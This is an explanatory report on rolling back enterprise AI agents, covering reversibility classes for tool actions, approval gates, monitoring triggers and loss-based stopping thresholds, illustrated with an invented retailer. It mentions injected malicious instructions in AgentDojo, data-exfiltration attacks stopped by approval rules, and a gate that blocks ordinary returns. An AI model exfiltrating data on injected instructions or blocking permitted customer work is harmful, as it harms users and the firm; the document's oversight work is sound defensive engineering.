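# Rolling back enterprise AI agents: stopping criteria and actions that cannot be undone

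## What rolling back an agent restores and what it leaves in place

An enterprise AI agent is a large language model that can act in a firm's business systems. The model reads a request, picks a tool (a function run by other software, such as "issue refund" or "change address"), reads the result and repeats this until the task is done. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, limit the term "agent" to systems that carry out multi-step plans with observable side effects, such as new files and outgoing messages, which excludes chatbots that only answer questions. Some firms already run hundreds of agents. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security study of agents that restart from saved states, cites more than 300 specialised agents at the steelmaker Tata Steel and more than 200 at the IT company Cognizant, where they serve 350,000 employees.

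When an agent goes wrong, the firm can pause it or roll it back. A pause temporarily stops some or all of the agent's actions while people investigate. A rollback replaces the live version of the agent with an earlier one, or withdraws the agent. Both steps affect only future actions. Refunds already paid stay paid, emails stay in customers' inboxes, and whatever the agent wrote into the firm's databases or its own memory remains there until someone repairs it. The firm therefore has to work out what a rollback restores and plan the remaining repairs separately.

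### Agent versions and staged release

An agent version is the model, prompt, tools, permissions and retrieval sources that together determine how an agent behaves at a given time. The prompt is the firm's standing instruction to the model. Retrieval sources are documents, such as a returns policy, that the agent looks up while it works.

Published definitions differ slightly on what an agent's configuration includes. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, by Wang and Qi (2026) at the software company Uniphore, counts model weights, system prompt, tool definitions and skills. *AgentCore harness versioning and endpoints*, the documentation for an agent-hosting service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists model, system prompt, tools, memory, limits and environment. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, includes persistent memory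 (information an agent stores in one session and uses in later ones) in the configuration. For a rollback, it is safer to treat memory separately, because the agent rewrites it while running. The AWS documentation treats memory as one of the settings in a version but does not describe restoring what the agent has stored.

A careful firm releases a new version in stages, serving a small share of users first and raising that share as long as the results hold up. The practice is older than AI agents, and most engineers still call it a canary release, the name used in *Canary Release* (2014), an entry on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website. For agents, AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends starting at 5–10% of traffic. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a version that fails on 20% of requests but serves only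 5% of traffic, which raises the overall failure rate by just one percentage point, though the users affected by those failures still need a remedy.

### How ordinary software goes back

Rolling back a conventional program is usually quick because the old version still exists, and engineers only have to send traffic back to it. Rollback works the same way on Amazon's agent service. Versions can't be changed once they are created, and each endpoint (the address that receives requests) points to one version. A rollback points the endpoint to an earlier version.

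Stored data is the known exception. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes a release that starts compressing data before saving it. Once compressed records exist, the old program cannot read them, so rolling back breaks the service. Amazon's remedy is to split the change into two releases. The first enables every server to read both formats but keeps writing the old one. The second, deployed some days later, switches to writing the new format. Engineers can safely reverse the second release, but they can no longer return to the program that preceded the first, because it cannot read the compressed data.

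Database migrations, which change the structure of a database, are even harder to roll back. freeCodeCamp's *How to Manage Blue-Green Deployments on AWS ECS with Database Migrations* points out that dropping a column can't easily be undone, so instant rollback is no longer possible. The usual defence is the expand-contract pattern, which adds the new column beside the old one and removes the old one only when no version in use still needs it.

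Agents differ from ordinary software only in degree here, because rolling back ordinary software also leaves its past effects in place. If a billing program overcharges customers because its tax rate is wrong, restoring last week's version does not refund them.

Still, an agent's errors are much harder to trace than the billing fault. The billing fault follows a rule, so engineers can find the faulty line, work out which invoices it touched and recompute them. An agent chooses its actions at run time based on the wording of each conversation, and the same version may choose differently on a second try. Wang and Qi ran an unchanged agent twice on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers and a simulated booking database, and the outcome changed on 8% of the tasks. The simulated customers also vary between runs, so the model is not the only cause. Finding the bad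 sentence in a prompt therefore doesn't identify which customers it affected, and somebody has to review what the agent did in each conversation to find out.

An agent can also affect more systems in a single task. One complaint about a late parcel can lead to a payment, an email and an edit to the customer database, and no single undo covers all three. The email goes out in the firm's name, although no employee wrote or approved it, and the customer may act on it. Many agents also store what they learn. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, includes customer-support agents that carry a case across many sessions and operators. It warns that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily.

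### An invented retailer

Take an invented retailer whose customer-service agent answers questions, issues refunds, sends emails and edits customer records. A new version goes live, takes 1,000 conversations a day and runs for 36 hours, which makes 1,500 conversations. In that time it

- issues 30 wrong refunds averaging $60, or $1,800 in all;
- sends 45 emails promising a benefit that the firm's policy does not allow;
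- makes 90 wrong address changes;
- writes one false policy note to the memory that all the agent's sessions share.

The 36 hours are the faulty period, which runs from the release of a faulty agent version to its last action. Even if each of these errors fell in a different conversation, nearly nine in ten conversations contained none of them, so a manager who read a handful of transcripts could easily have seen nothing wrong.

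### Five layers

Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into its own context, which software can always restore by cutting off the text of a run at an earlier point, and the state of the outside world, which can be restored only in part. This division suits a single run, but it is too coarse for a firm that withdraws a version of an agent after 1,500 conversations. Five layers describe that case better. For instance, a note in shared memory is only text, but cutting back the run that produced it does not affect other sessions that have since read it.

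| Layer | In the invented example | Once the old version is live again |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version | The faulty combination of model, prompt, tools, permissions and retrieval sources | The earlier combination governs new conversations |
| Unfinished tasks | Conversations still open when the firm acts | They run on under the faulty version, or stop halfway |
| Persistent memory | One false policy note | The note stays, and the old version can read it |
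| Internal records | 90 wrong addresses | The addresses stay wrong |
| Effects on outsiders | 30 refunds and 45 emails | Customers keep the money and the promises |

**Agent version.** A rollback restores this layer if the firm kept a copy. Wang and Qi changed an agent's prompt, wrote the saved original back and compared results task by task. The restored agent matched the original on 95% of 20 test tasks, the same rate at which the untouched agent matched itself on a repeat run. They then hid the old prompt and had an automatic optimiser write an undo. Three such undos matched the original on an average of about 83% of 30 tasks, while the untouched agent matched itself on 98%. The saved copy's success is unsurprising because the restored prompt was identical. The experiment covered only prompt edits, but it shows why a firm should keep every old version rather than rely on reconstructing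 one.

The copy also has to be complete. AWS recommends keeping prompts in one store and tool permissions, decision boundaries and escalation thresholds in another, so a team that reverts only the prompt ends up running a combination it may never have tested. AWS also recommends restoring a baseline, which is a version the team has explicitly marked as known to be good. The previous version may not be good, since it may have gone live only an hour earlier.

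AWS sets a target of under five minutes for the restoration. At the invented retailer's rate of 1,000 conversations a day, about 42 more conversations would reach the faulty version during an hour-long rollback, compared with three or four during a five-minute one. Speed therefore helps, but it doesn't change the 1,500 conversations that have already taken place.

Restoring an agent's old version may not affect tasks already in progress. According to an answer to *How to delete old runtime versions in AgentCore* on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, sessions already open on the hosting service finish on the version they started with, and only new sessions use the replacement. A forum answer is weak evidence about a product that changes often, but the design it describes is sensible for ordinary releases because it avoids cutting customers off mid-conversation. When the version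 being replaced is faulty, however, open sessions keep running it, so the operator would have to end those sessions as well as change the version.

Ending a task partway through leaves work half done. For example, a refund may have gone out while the order still shows as unpaid. Restarting the task may then send the customer a second refund. Ding and colleagues explain that an agent restored to an earlier point tends to word its next request slightly differently, so the receiving system treats it as a new request. *Safe to Resume?* tested five systems that save and restore agents mid-run and found that recovery failures were common, including mismatches with outside systems and unrecorded effects.

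Some writers use "rollback" for an operation on a single run. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as returning one execution to a checkpoint and carrying out compensation, which means taking further actions to offset what the run had already done. In this report, rollback means replacing an agent version, which does not include even that partial repair.

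**Persistent memory.** The false policy note survives the rollback because it was never part of the version. In Amazon's example, the old program cannot read the compressed data that the new one wrote, so it fails and engineers notice. The retailer's old agent can read the note, so it may apply the false policy even with the old prompt and model restored, and no error message will appear.

Shared memory weakens staged release for the same reason. Google warns that a bad new version can harm the part of the service still running the old one if the two share components, and shared memory is one such component. Deleting the note may not be enough either. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) observes that removing one object does not show that summaries, search indices, workflow rules and shared documents are free of its influence. Research has paid little attention to the problem. Ding and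 colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works they examined exposed any rollback mechanism.

**Internal records.** The 90 wrong addresses sit in a system of record, the database that a business treats as authoritative for a kind of fact. Changing the agent version does not correct them, because it does not write to that database. Wang and Qi give some idea of how widely a change can affect outcomes before anyone reverses it. They deployed three new prompts, one at a time, on the 50 airline tasks, which the benchmark scores mainly by whether the booking database ends in the right state. The new prompts altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, and a rollback would not have reversed any of those outcomes. Twenty task outcomes flipped to failure and 18 to success, so the average success rate barely moved. The 17% figure comes from a simulation and does not measure damage,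 since about half the flips were improvements.

The retailer needs more than a backup to restore an address exactly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five reversibility classes and sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An address change that meets all three conditions will stop meeting the third once a courier collects a parcel labelled with the wrong address.

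An agent's refunds and emails reach people outside the firm. Lonkar says rollback restores configuration but cannot reverse irreversible external actions, and Ding and colleagues explain that the agent does not own the things it has changed. Some of these effects can still be compensated for. Zhai and colleagues include sent emails in this group because a correction can follow, but they class settled payments and the deletion of unique data with no backup as irreversible. A retailer's classification of payments need not be this strict, since a customer may agree to return the money if the firm asks.

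The invented retailer must therefore still pursue or write off the $1,800 it paid out in 30 refunds, and customers still have its 45 emails and good reason to believe them. If one of those customers writes in to claim the benefit, the restored agent may well follow the correct policy and refuse, and the firm will then have told the same person two different things.

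## Which agent actions can be undone

Before deploying an agent, a firm can work out which of the agent's actions it could later reverse. The answer affects what the agent may do unsupervised and how much repair work remains after a rollback.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, authority to write it back and no outside observer. Each can fail on its own. Suppose the invented retailer's database keeps every old address, but the agent can edit an address only while the customer's case is open. Once the case closes, the old address is still on record, but the agent no longer has authority to restore it, so a clerk has to do it.

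Their five classes run from actions that change nothing to actions that nobody can take back. They attach a suggested rule to each.

| Class | Defining condition | Suggested rule | Invented retail example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify someone | Changing the priority of an internal ticket |
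| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget | Ordering stock from a supplier that accepts cancellations for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access | Ask every time | Suspending a customer's account |
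| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act alone | Emailing a customer |

An action with several effects gets the highest class among them, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. The classes assume that each call works as requested, so they don't cover broken tools. The invented retailer's wrong refunds are still covered, because the payment system did what the agent asked. A refund to a customer's card fits R3 best, since recovering the money depends on the customer. Store credit that the firm can cancel before the customer spends it would be in a lower class.

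### Arguments, timing and observers

A tool's name often isn't enough to determine an action's class. Suppose the retailer holds each outgoing email for ten minutes. During that time, the firm can cancel the email before anyone outside reads it, so sending is restorable. Once the email is delivered, sending becomes R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because deleting it doesn't make the reader forget it. Publishing an edit has the same effect. Staff can restore a private draft of the returns policy from its history, but once the text is on the public help page, customers may have relied on it.

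Side effects are harder to classify. Many customer databases automatically send a confirmation when an address changes. Waghmare and Sufi currently ignore such notices and classify the change by whether the address itself can be restored. A reviewer who counts every possible notice would choose a higher class, and Waghmare and Sufi concede that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

A call's class can also depend on its arguments, the details the agent fills in. An editing tool may have a preview mode that changes nothing, while a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, can call a function that alters data. During their review, an AI assistant missed an option that makes a web page search tool write its results to a file, and suggested R0 for the tool. Their classifier therefore lowers a class only for narrow forms of a call that someone has identified as safer, and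 keeps the higher class when an argument is missing.

Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on software the firm does not control. In one set of tests, browser tabs containing an unsaved draft were closed and then reopened. Text in a plain text box came back in full in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich editor was lost in all three. The browsers were tested with different methods, so the difference may not come from the browser alone. Still, whether an agent destroys a half-written reply by closing a colleague's tab depends on details that the label "close tab" leaves out.

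A firm can lower the class of some actions by saving the earlier state first, but this doesn't work for payments or disclosures. The system must confirm that the copy exists before the call goes ahead. If the copy fails, the action keeps its original class.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to a registry they built of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. They labelled 62.1% of the tools R0, 5.8% R1, 3.4% R2, 7.3% R3 and 21.5% R4. Of the 203 tools that have any effect, 57% are R4 and 15% are restorable. These figures do not measure use, because each tool counts once however often agents call it.

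The labels are also drafts, written and audited with AI assistance, and the human check on them was weak. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving batches of AI-proposed ratings. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. No second person rated the tools, so the study can't show whether independent reviewers would agree. Sufi disagreed most often with the R1 labels. Of the 31 tools that the registry called restorable, Sufi left one in R1 and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. A firm that lets its agent take R1 actions without asking should check those labels first.

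The Model Context Protocol (2026) also lets toolmakers label their tools with four yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside its local environment. By default, a tool without hints counts as destructive and able to reach outside that environment. Client software must distrust the hints unless they come from a trusted server, because they aren't guaranteed to be accurate.

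Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. The translated class differed from the registry's for 118 tools, or 24.5%. It was higher for 85 and lower for 33. No translation could produce R2, because the hints don't cover compensation. If a firm used the hints to decide when to require approval, 20 tools classed as R2 or above in the registry would run without approval. Ten of those have a read-only hint but are classed as irreversible in the registry. Another 41 tools would require approval that is unnecessary under the registry's classes. Because the registry is itself a draft, the comparison can't establish which label is wrong in any given case.

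The hints may become more detailed. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) counts five proposals for new hints. The Model Context Protocol community has also listed as an open question whether hints should be able to change between calls. If they could, a tool could distinguish a private edit from a published one.

### Undo commands under test

A tool's undo command may fail in practice. Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo commands on small files and databases made for the tests, and the most common problem was that someone else had made legitimate changes after the agent's.

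The first test compared three ways of reversing an agent's edit to a text file. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file worked whenever nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. When somebody had, it erased that person's work in all eight trials. The second method restored the copy only if the file was unchanged since the agent's edit, so it preserved later work but left the agent's error in place. The third method merged the versions. It removed the error and kept the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, but stopped without acting when they were on the same line.

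In Git, the system programmers use to track versions of their files, the documented undo moves the project's history back by one saved change, or commit. It worked on an ordinary commit by the agent. But after a colleague had added another commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's there. The colleague's file survived on disk. The undo also lost information about a merge in progress, which contradicts the registry's R1 label for that tool.

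In a test with SQLite, a small database program, the agent's tool created a table, a row was added on behalf of another user, and the table was then deleted. The database matched its original state exactly, so a check comparing only "before" and "after" would have passed, but the other user's row was gone. The database's own rollback command could not reverse updates to existing rows, because the tool had already made each update permanent by the time it returned. A saved copy of the old value allowed a repair, as long as nobody had changed the same row since.

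Each scenario used only two or four text variants, and no two people wrote at the same moment. The tests show that these failures can occur, but not how often. They still give the invented retailer enough reason not to fix 90 addresses by restoring last night's copy of the customer database, which would also delete every valid change made since.

### Two other ways to classify actions

Zhai and colleagues sort agent actions into four classes. Class I actions leave the world unchanged, class R actions have an exact inverse, class K actions can be compensated, and class X actions have no compensation at an acceptable cost. They call class I "idempotent", but that word usually also covers actions that change something the first time and have no further effect when repeated, such as setting an address to a given value.

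From these classes they derive a reversibility ratio for a task T:

ρ(T) = (number of available tools in class I or R) ÷ (number of available tools)

Suppose the invented retailer gives its agent eight tools. Three read orders, customer records and the returns policy, so they are class I. Three edit ticket tags, internal notes and addresses, and are class R as long as nobody outside the retailer has acted on the change. Sending an email is class K. Issuing a refund is class X because the classification treats settled payments as irreversible. Six of the eight tools are in class I or R, so the ratio is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. If the retailer removes the refund tool and leaves refunds to its staff, the ratio rises to 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86.

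A firm can calculate ρ before the agent does anything, so it is useful for deciding which tools to give the agent. A firm can't use it to decide whether a particular call should go ahead, and it doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. The retailer's ratio is 0.75 whether the agent issues one refund a week or 30 in 36 hours. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n steps should contain at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs, which would be two in an eight-step conversation at the retailer. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, and a conversation with a customer who asks where a parcel is may include no such actions.

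They also argue that better planning can't reduce the harm from an action already taken. Only better tools can, for example by adding a way to cancel. This follows from their definitions, so the experiments mainly measure how much it matters. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, a user contradicted the agent's first hard-to-reverse action right after the agent took it. Their recovery method goes back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and compensates for what followed. It scored 3.70 out of 5 when every tool was reversible and 2.92 when ρ was 0.25. The score of an agent that knew the final instruction from the start also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, so some of the decline came from the tasks themselves.

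Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, assess each call just before the agent makes it. Their program searches for a sequence of further calls that would reverse the proposed one, using a hand-written list of which tools undo which and a current view of the database. Each step in the sequence receives a score between 0 and 1:

- An exact inverse scores w, the list-writer's confidence in the entry.
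- An action that reverses itself under some condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating action scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for a cost such as a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and the program refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. A compensating step with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855 and passes. Adding an outgoing email to the sequence lowers its score to 0. The firm can inspect the proposed reversal, but the program never runs it, so a high score does not prove that recovery would work.

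The three schemes classify an email to a customer differently because they apply different standards. Waghmare and Sufi rate it R4, Kang and colleagues score it 0, and Zhai and colleagues place it in class K. A correction may leave the firm and the customer in an acceptable position, which is enough for class K, but the customer has still read the first email. The stricter classification is safer when a firm is deciding whether to let an agent send messages unsupervised. The looser one is more useful after a rollback, because it identifies the customers who should receive a correction.

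### The cost of asking or refusing

A firm that stops every hard-to-reverse action may stop much of the agent's work. Waghmare and Sufi estimated this burden by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on τ²-bench and AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. They counted the calls at which a rule would have required approval. They did not rerun the agent, so the replay does not show what would have happened after a refusal.

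In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their rule would have produced 1,904 approval requests. A much simpler rule that requires approval before every change would have produced 1,895, so the detailed classes did not reduce the number of requests. Retail accounted for 776 requests in 456 runs, or 1.7 per conversation. If the invented retailer's conversations were similar, its 1,000 conversations a day would produce about 1,700 requests.

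Once the agent has read data in a session, the detailed rule treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. This rule would have stopped all 29 of the successful attacks that could be linked to a particular action, compared with 18 for the simple rule. All 11 additional cases depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Another 18 successful attacks could not be linked to an action.

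Kang and colleagues tested a gate, a program that refuses some of an agent's tool calls outright. They ran six models, most of them small, on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and domain. Adding the gate raised average task scores in eight of the 18 combinations. The clearest gains were on airline tasks, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, the model that scored highest without the gate fell from 0.455 to 0.213 with it. The gate most often blocked that model from processing returns and exchanges, which are ordinary customer requests.

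Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. A separate test removed every entry that applied to airline tools except those marking actions as irreversible, so the program refused almost any change. The score rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 with the full list. Simply refusing changes might therefore have helped these weak agents just as much. The scores measure completed tasks, and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the experiment can't show how much damage the gate prevented. For a retailer, asking a person about a return makes more sense than refusing it.

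### How often agents take irreversible actions

Field data suggest that irreversible actions are a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's developer API. Only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

The figure probably understates the share for a customer-service agent. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering and at most a few percent from customer service. Because the sample counts individual calls, it gives extra weight to long coding tasks, in which an agent may edit the same file dozens of times. Anthropic also used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls. It could not inspect the underlying data because of privacy limits, and it could not separate real use from tests. The data cover only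 Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026.

In the simulated retail runs, 776 of 3,591 calls, or about 22%, needed approval under Waghmare and Sufi's rule. That share is much higher than the 0.8% for a mix of agents dominated by programming, but it includes compensable and hard-to-recover actions as well as irreversible ones. It may be a better guide to how many calls could leave a retailer with repair work.

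The retail runs averaged about eight calls each, so even at the lower rate of 0.8%, the hypothetical retailer's agent would take roughly 63 irreversible actions a day. Most would presumably be correct and need no reversal, but if a version turned out to be faulty, the firm would have to check all of them.

### Reversibility and severity

An action that can be undone may still do serious damage before anyone reverses it, and some irreversible actions are harmless. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of actions separately, on a scale from 1 to 10. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, although reading a record does not change it. Automatic meeting reminders cannot be recalled once they arrive, but sending them averaged 1.7. The ratings are rough and mainly useful for comparing actions.

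Waghmare and Sufi likewise say that their classes do not replace limits based on severity. In their replay, a rule that triggered requests only for high-severity actions cut the requests in ordinary runs to 1,087, but it would have stopped only nine of the 29 attacks.

At the hypothetical retailer, the 30 wrong refunds are harder to reverse than most of the 90 wrong addresses, but the refunds cost $1,800 at most. One wrong address could send a customer's medicine to a stranger. The retailer might reasonably let the agent issue small refunds within a daily budget but require a person to approve an address change when a parcel is about to ship.

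## Measurements and thresholds that trigger a rollback

A trigger is a stated condition, measured or judged, for pausing an agent or rolling it back. Lonkar requires every staged release to have an explicit stop condition, an explicit authority to stop, and pass criteria that the firm fixes beforehand. Fixing the criteria beforehand matters because a team that sets them after seeing the results can usually find some that the new version passes.

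### What firms can measure

The table covers nine measurements for a customer-service agent. The delays are rough estimates and depend on how much checking the firm does.

| Measurement | How soon it can reveal a fault | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations | Minutes if software checks every reply, days if staff read samples | Breaches of rules that nobody wrote into the check |
| Wrong or unusually large refunds | At once for large ones; after a check against the order for the rest | Wrong refunds of ordinary size, if the firm checks only the amount |
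| Data exposure | At once if a scan recognises the data, otherwise when someone reports it | Ordinary-looking details sent to the wrong person |
| Complaints | Hours to weeks | Errors that benefit the customer or that the customer hasn't noticed |
| Repeat contacts | Days | Customers who give up |
| Handovers to staff | Minutes to hours | Cases that the agent should have handed over but kept |
| Reversals by staff | When an employee next opens the case | Cases that nobody reopens |
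| Tool errors | Seconds | Wrong requests that the tool accepts |
| Cost | Seconds to minutes | Faults that use no more computing than correct work |

At the invented retailer, the fastest measurements would have shown almost nothing. The payment system accepted all 30 wrong refunds, so there were no tool errors, and a wrong refund takes about as much computing as a correct one. A $200 limit on each refund would have let most of them through, because they averaged $60. AWS's *Observability and monitoring* suggests alarms for support agents on high failure rates, jumps in cost per session and slow responses, but these probably wouldn't have gone off either.

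Complaints tend to come late and give a skewed picture of an agent's errors. Customers who received money they weren't owed have little reason to complain. Those who were wrongly promised a benefit will complain only once the firm refuses it, and those with a wrong address on file will find out only when a parcel fails to arrive. Reversals by staff are better evidence, since an employee who knows the case has judged the agent wrong, but they happen only if somebody opens the case. Handovers to staff are ambiguous, because a rise may mean the agent can no longer cope and a fall may mean it has started to decide cases it used to pass on.

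AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* therefore recommends monitoring the agent's behaviour, such as how often it chooses each tool or hands over a case, as well as its speed and error rate. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, also lists data-leak alerts and an abnormal mix of tool calls among its rollback triggers. The retailer could count refunds per 100 conversations. The faulty version's wrong refunds would add two to that figure, and staff could see the rise without judging whether any single refund was wrong. They would still have to rule out an innocent cause, such as a batch of defective kettles.

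### Single events, rates and comparisons

Some triggers need only one event. The retailer might stop its agent the first time it sends one customer's details to another, or block any refund above a set amount. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* applies the same idea to spending, with budgets per task and per day that software checks before each call. Such limits work fast and need no statistics, but they suit only events that a good version of the agent almost never causes. If the retailer withdrew its agent after any wrong refund, it would end up withdrawing good versions too, since even they make some, as good employees do.

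For more common errors, the firm can set a limit on the error rate, such as the share of conversations with a wrong refund, but it needs enough conversations to measure that rate. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed prompt 5–10% of traffic, watching it for 24–48 hours and rolling back immediately if it meets fewer of its set requirements or users become less satisfied. At the invented retailer, that would mean between 50 and 200 conversations. The faulty version issues a wrong refund in 2% of conversations, so staff could expect between one and four wrong refunds. The chance of seeing none is 36% with 50 conversations (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36) and about 2% with 200. Both figures assume that the errors are independent and that someone checks every refund correctly.

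A comparison helps when nobody knows what rate is normal. The best comparison is usually with the old version running at the same time on randomly assigned customers, because the season, promotions and delivery problems then affect both versions. Last month's results are less reliable. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a paper on machine-learning models whose data change over time, points out that the period used for comparison may also be shifting. AWS recommends testing for statistical significance before acting on a difference between versions. Even a simultaneous comparison can fail if the versions share a memory. Once the retailer's faulty version has stored its false policy note, the old version can read it too, so both may get worse and the difference between them may shrink.

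Comparing the agent with human staff helps a firm decide whether to give the work back to people, but the decision to restore the agent's previous version depends on comparing the two versions. An agent can make fewer mistakes than staff and still be worse than its previous version, in which case the firm should restore that version but needn't give the work back to people. Any comparison with staff should also adjust for case difficulty, because staff often receive the difficult cases that the agent hands over, which raises their error rate.

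Fixed limits can also miss slow changes, such as a handover rate that rises each week but may never exceed the limit. AWS therefore suggests collecting two to four weeks of data to establish a baseline for each agent, then looking for departures from it. Another AWS guide says at least one week. The retailer's fault lasted only 36 hours, so the baseline for detecting it would have to come from an earlier version of the agent. AWS recommends updating baselines as normal behaviour changes, weekly for an agent that engineers are still revising. This avoids alarms about legitimate changes, but a fault that persists for several weeks could become part of the baseline.

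### What published guidance leaves open

AWS recommends starting a rollback either by manual approval or automatically when an alarm in its monitoring service shows that quality has crossed a threshold. It gives numbers for the traffic share and the restoration time, but not for the quality threshold. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* calls for automatic rollback within minutes when an agent exceeds "quality thresholds". Microsoft teaches engineers to raise a new version's traffic only if output quality does not drop. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* names its triggers but gives no values for them.

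According to AWS's *Design principles*, a firm should define an agent's purpose and success criteria before deployment and derive its monitoring thresholds from them. It is reasonable to leave the thresholds to the firm, because a cloud provider doesn't know what a wrong refund costs its customer. But the firms that do know rarely publish their limits, so a new adopter has little to copy.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) gives a numerical rule for builds tested before release. A build passes if it meets its target on every quality measure. If any measure falls below a critical line, for example 70% of its target, the system rejects the build. A narrower miss puts the release on hold for engineers to examine. The 70% line is too loose for rare, costly errors. Suppose the retailer's target is that 99.5% of conversations contain no wrong refund. The critical line would be about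 69.7%, so the faulty version, at 98%, would be put on hold rather than rejected. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* treats the rollback margin and the length of the comparison period as variables to test, which is better than borrowing a round number.

Firms may also be growing warier of relying on automated checks. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two waves of a VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that let some changes go live on automated evaluation alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The question was about approving changes, not rolling them back, and two monthly results don't establish a trend.

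### How much time a loss limit allows

Without a published threshold, a firm can work one out from the loss it is willing to accept. For one kind of wrong action, the unrecovered loss is

L = v · p · c · (1 − r) · T

where

- v is the number of conversations per hour;
- p is the share of conversations that contain the wrong action;
- c is the cost of each wrong action;
- r is the share of that cost the firm later recovers;
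- T is the number of hours from release until the agent stops.

For the invented retailer's wrong refunds, v is about 41.7, p is 0.02 and c is $60. If the retailer recovers half the money, r is 0.5. The loss is then 41.7 × 0.02 × $60 × 0.5, which is $25 an hour, or $900 over 36 hours.

If the retailer will accept a loss of no more than $300, it has 12 hours from release to detect a fault, decide to stop the agent, and stop it. Most of that time should go to detection. Cutting restoration time from an hour to AWS's target of five minutes saves about $23, while finding the fault 12 hours sooner saves $300. Complaints that arrive after three days can't be the main trigger, because by then the loss would be $1,800.

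The $300 limit also equals ten wrong refunds, with $30 unrecovered on each. A count is easier to watch than a rate, but the firm can count only the refunds it has found to be wrong. If staff review 5% of conversations, each wrong refund they find represents about 20. They would find the first one after a day on average, when the loss would have reached $600.

Staged release gives the firm more time because it lowers v. At 5% of traffic, the retailer loses $1.25 an hour and takes ten days to reach $300. But losses from different kinds of error add up. If correcting each of the 90 wrong addresses took $10 of staff time, the retailer would lose another $25 an hour and reach $300 in six hours instead of 12.

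### Weighing false alarms

A low threshold also leads to needless rollbacks. Let F be the cost of rolling back a sound version, which includes the lost benefits of that version and, if no earlier one can take over, the cost of moving the work to people. Let L be the loss if a faulty version runs for a further period, and let q be the probability that the version is faulty. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F, and carrying on has an expected cost of q × L. The firm should stop when carrying on costs more:

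q × L > (1 − q) × F, or q > F ÷ (F + L)

If a needless rollback costs the retailer $300 and a further 36 hours of the fault would cost $900, the retailer should roll back the agent once the probability of a fault exceeds 300 ÷ (300 + 900), or 25%, even if there is probably no fault.

The threshold falls as the loss becomes harder to recover. The table keeps the retailer's other figures fixed and changes only r.

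| Share recovered | Loss over 36 hours | Time until the loss reaches $300 | Stop when the probability of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $180 | 60 hours | 62.5% |
| 50% | $900 | 12 hours | 25% |
| None | $1,800 | 6 hours | 14% |

The same evidence can therefore justify stopping one kind of action and not another. Suppose one new version in ten has the retailer's fault, and sound versions issue a wrong refund in one conversation in 200. Staff read 50 conversations chosen at random and find exactly one wrong refund. The chance of that result is 37.2% with the faulty version and 19.6% with a sound one, so the probability of a fault is

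(0.1 × 0.372) ÷ (0.1 × 0.372 + 0.9 × 0.196) ≈ 17%

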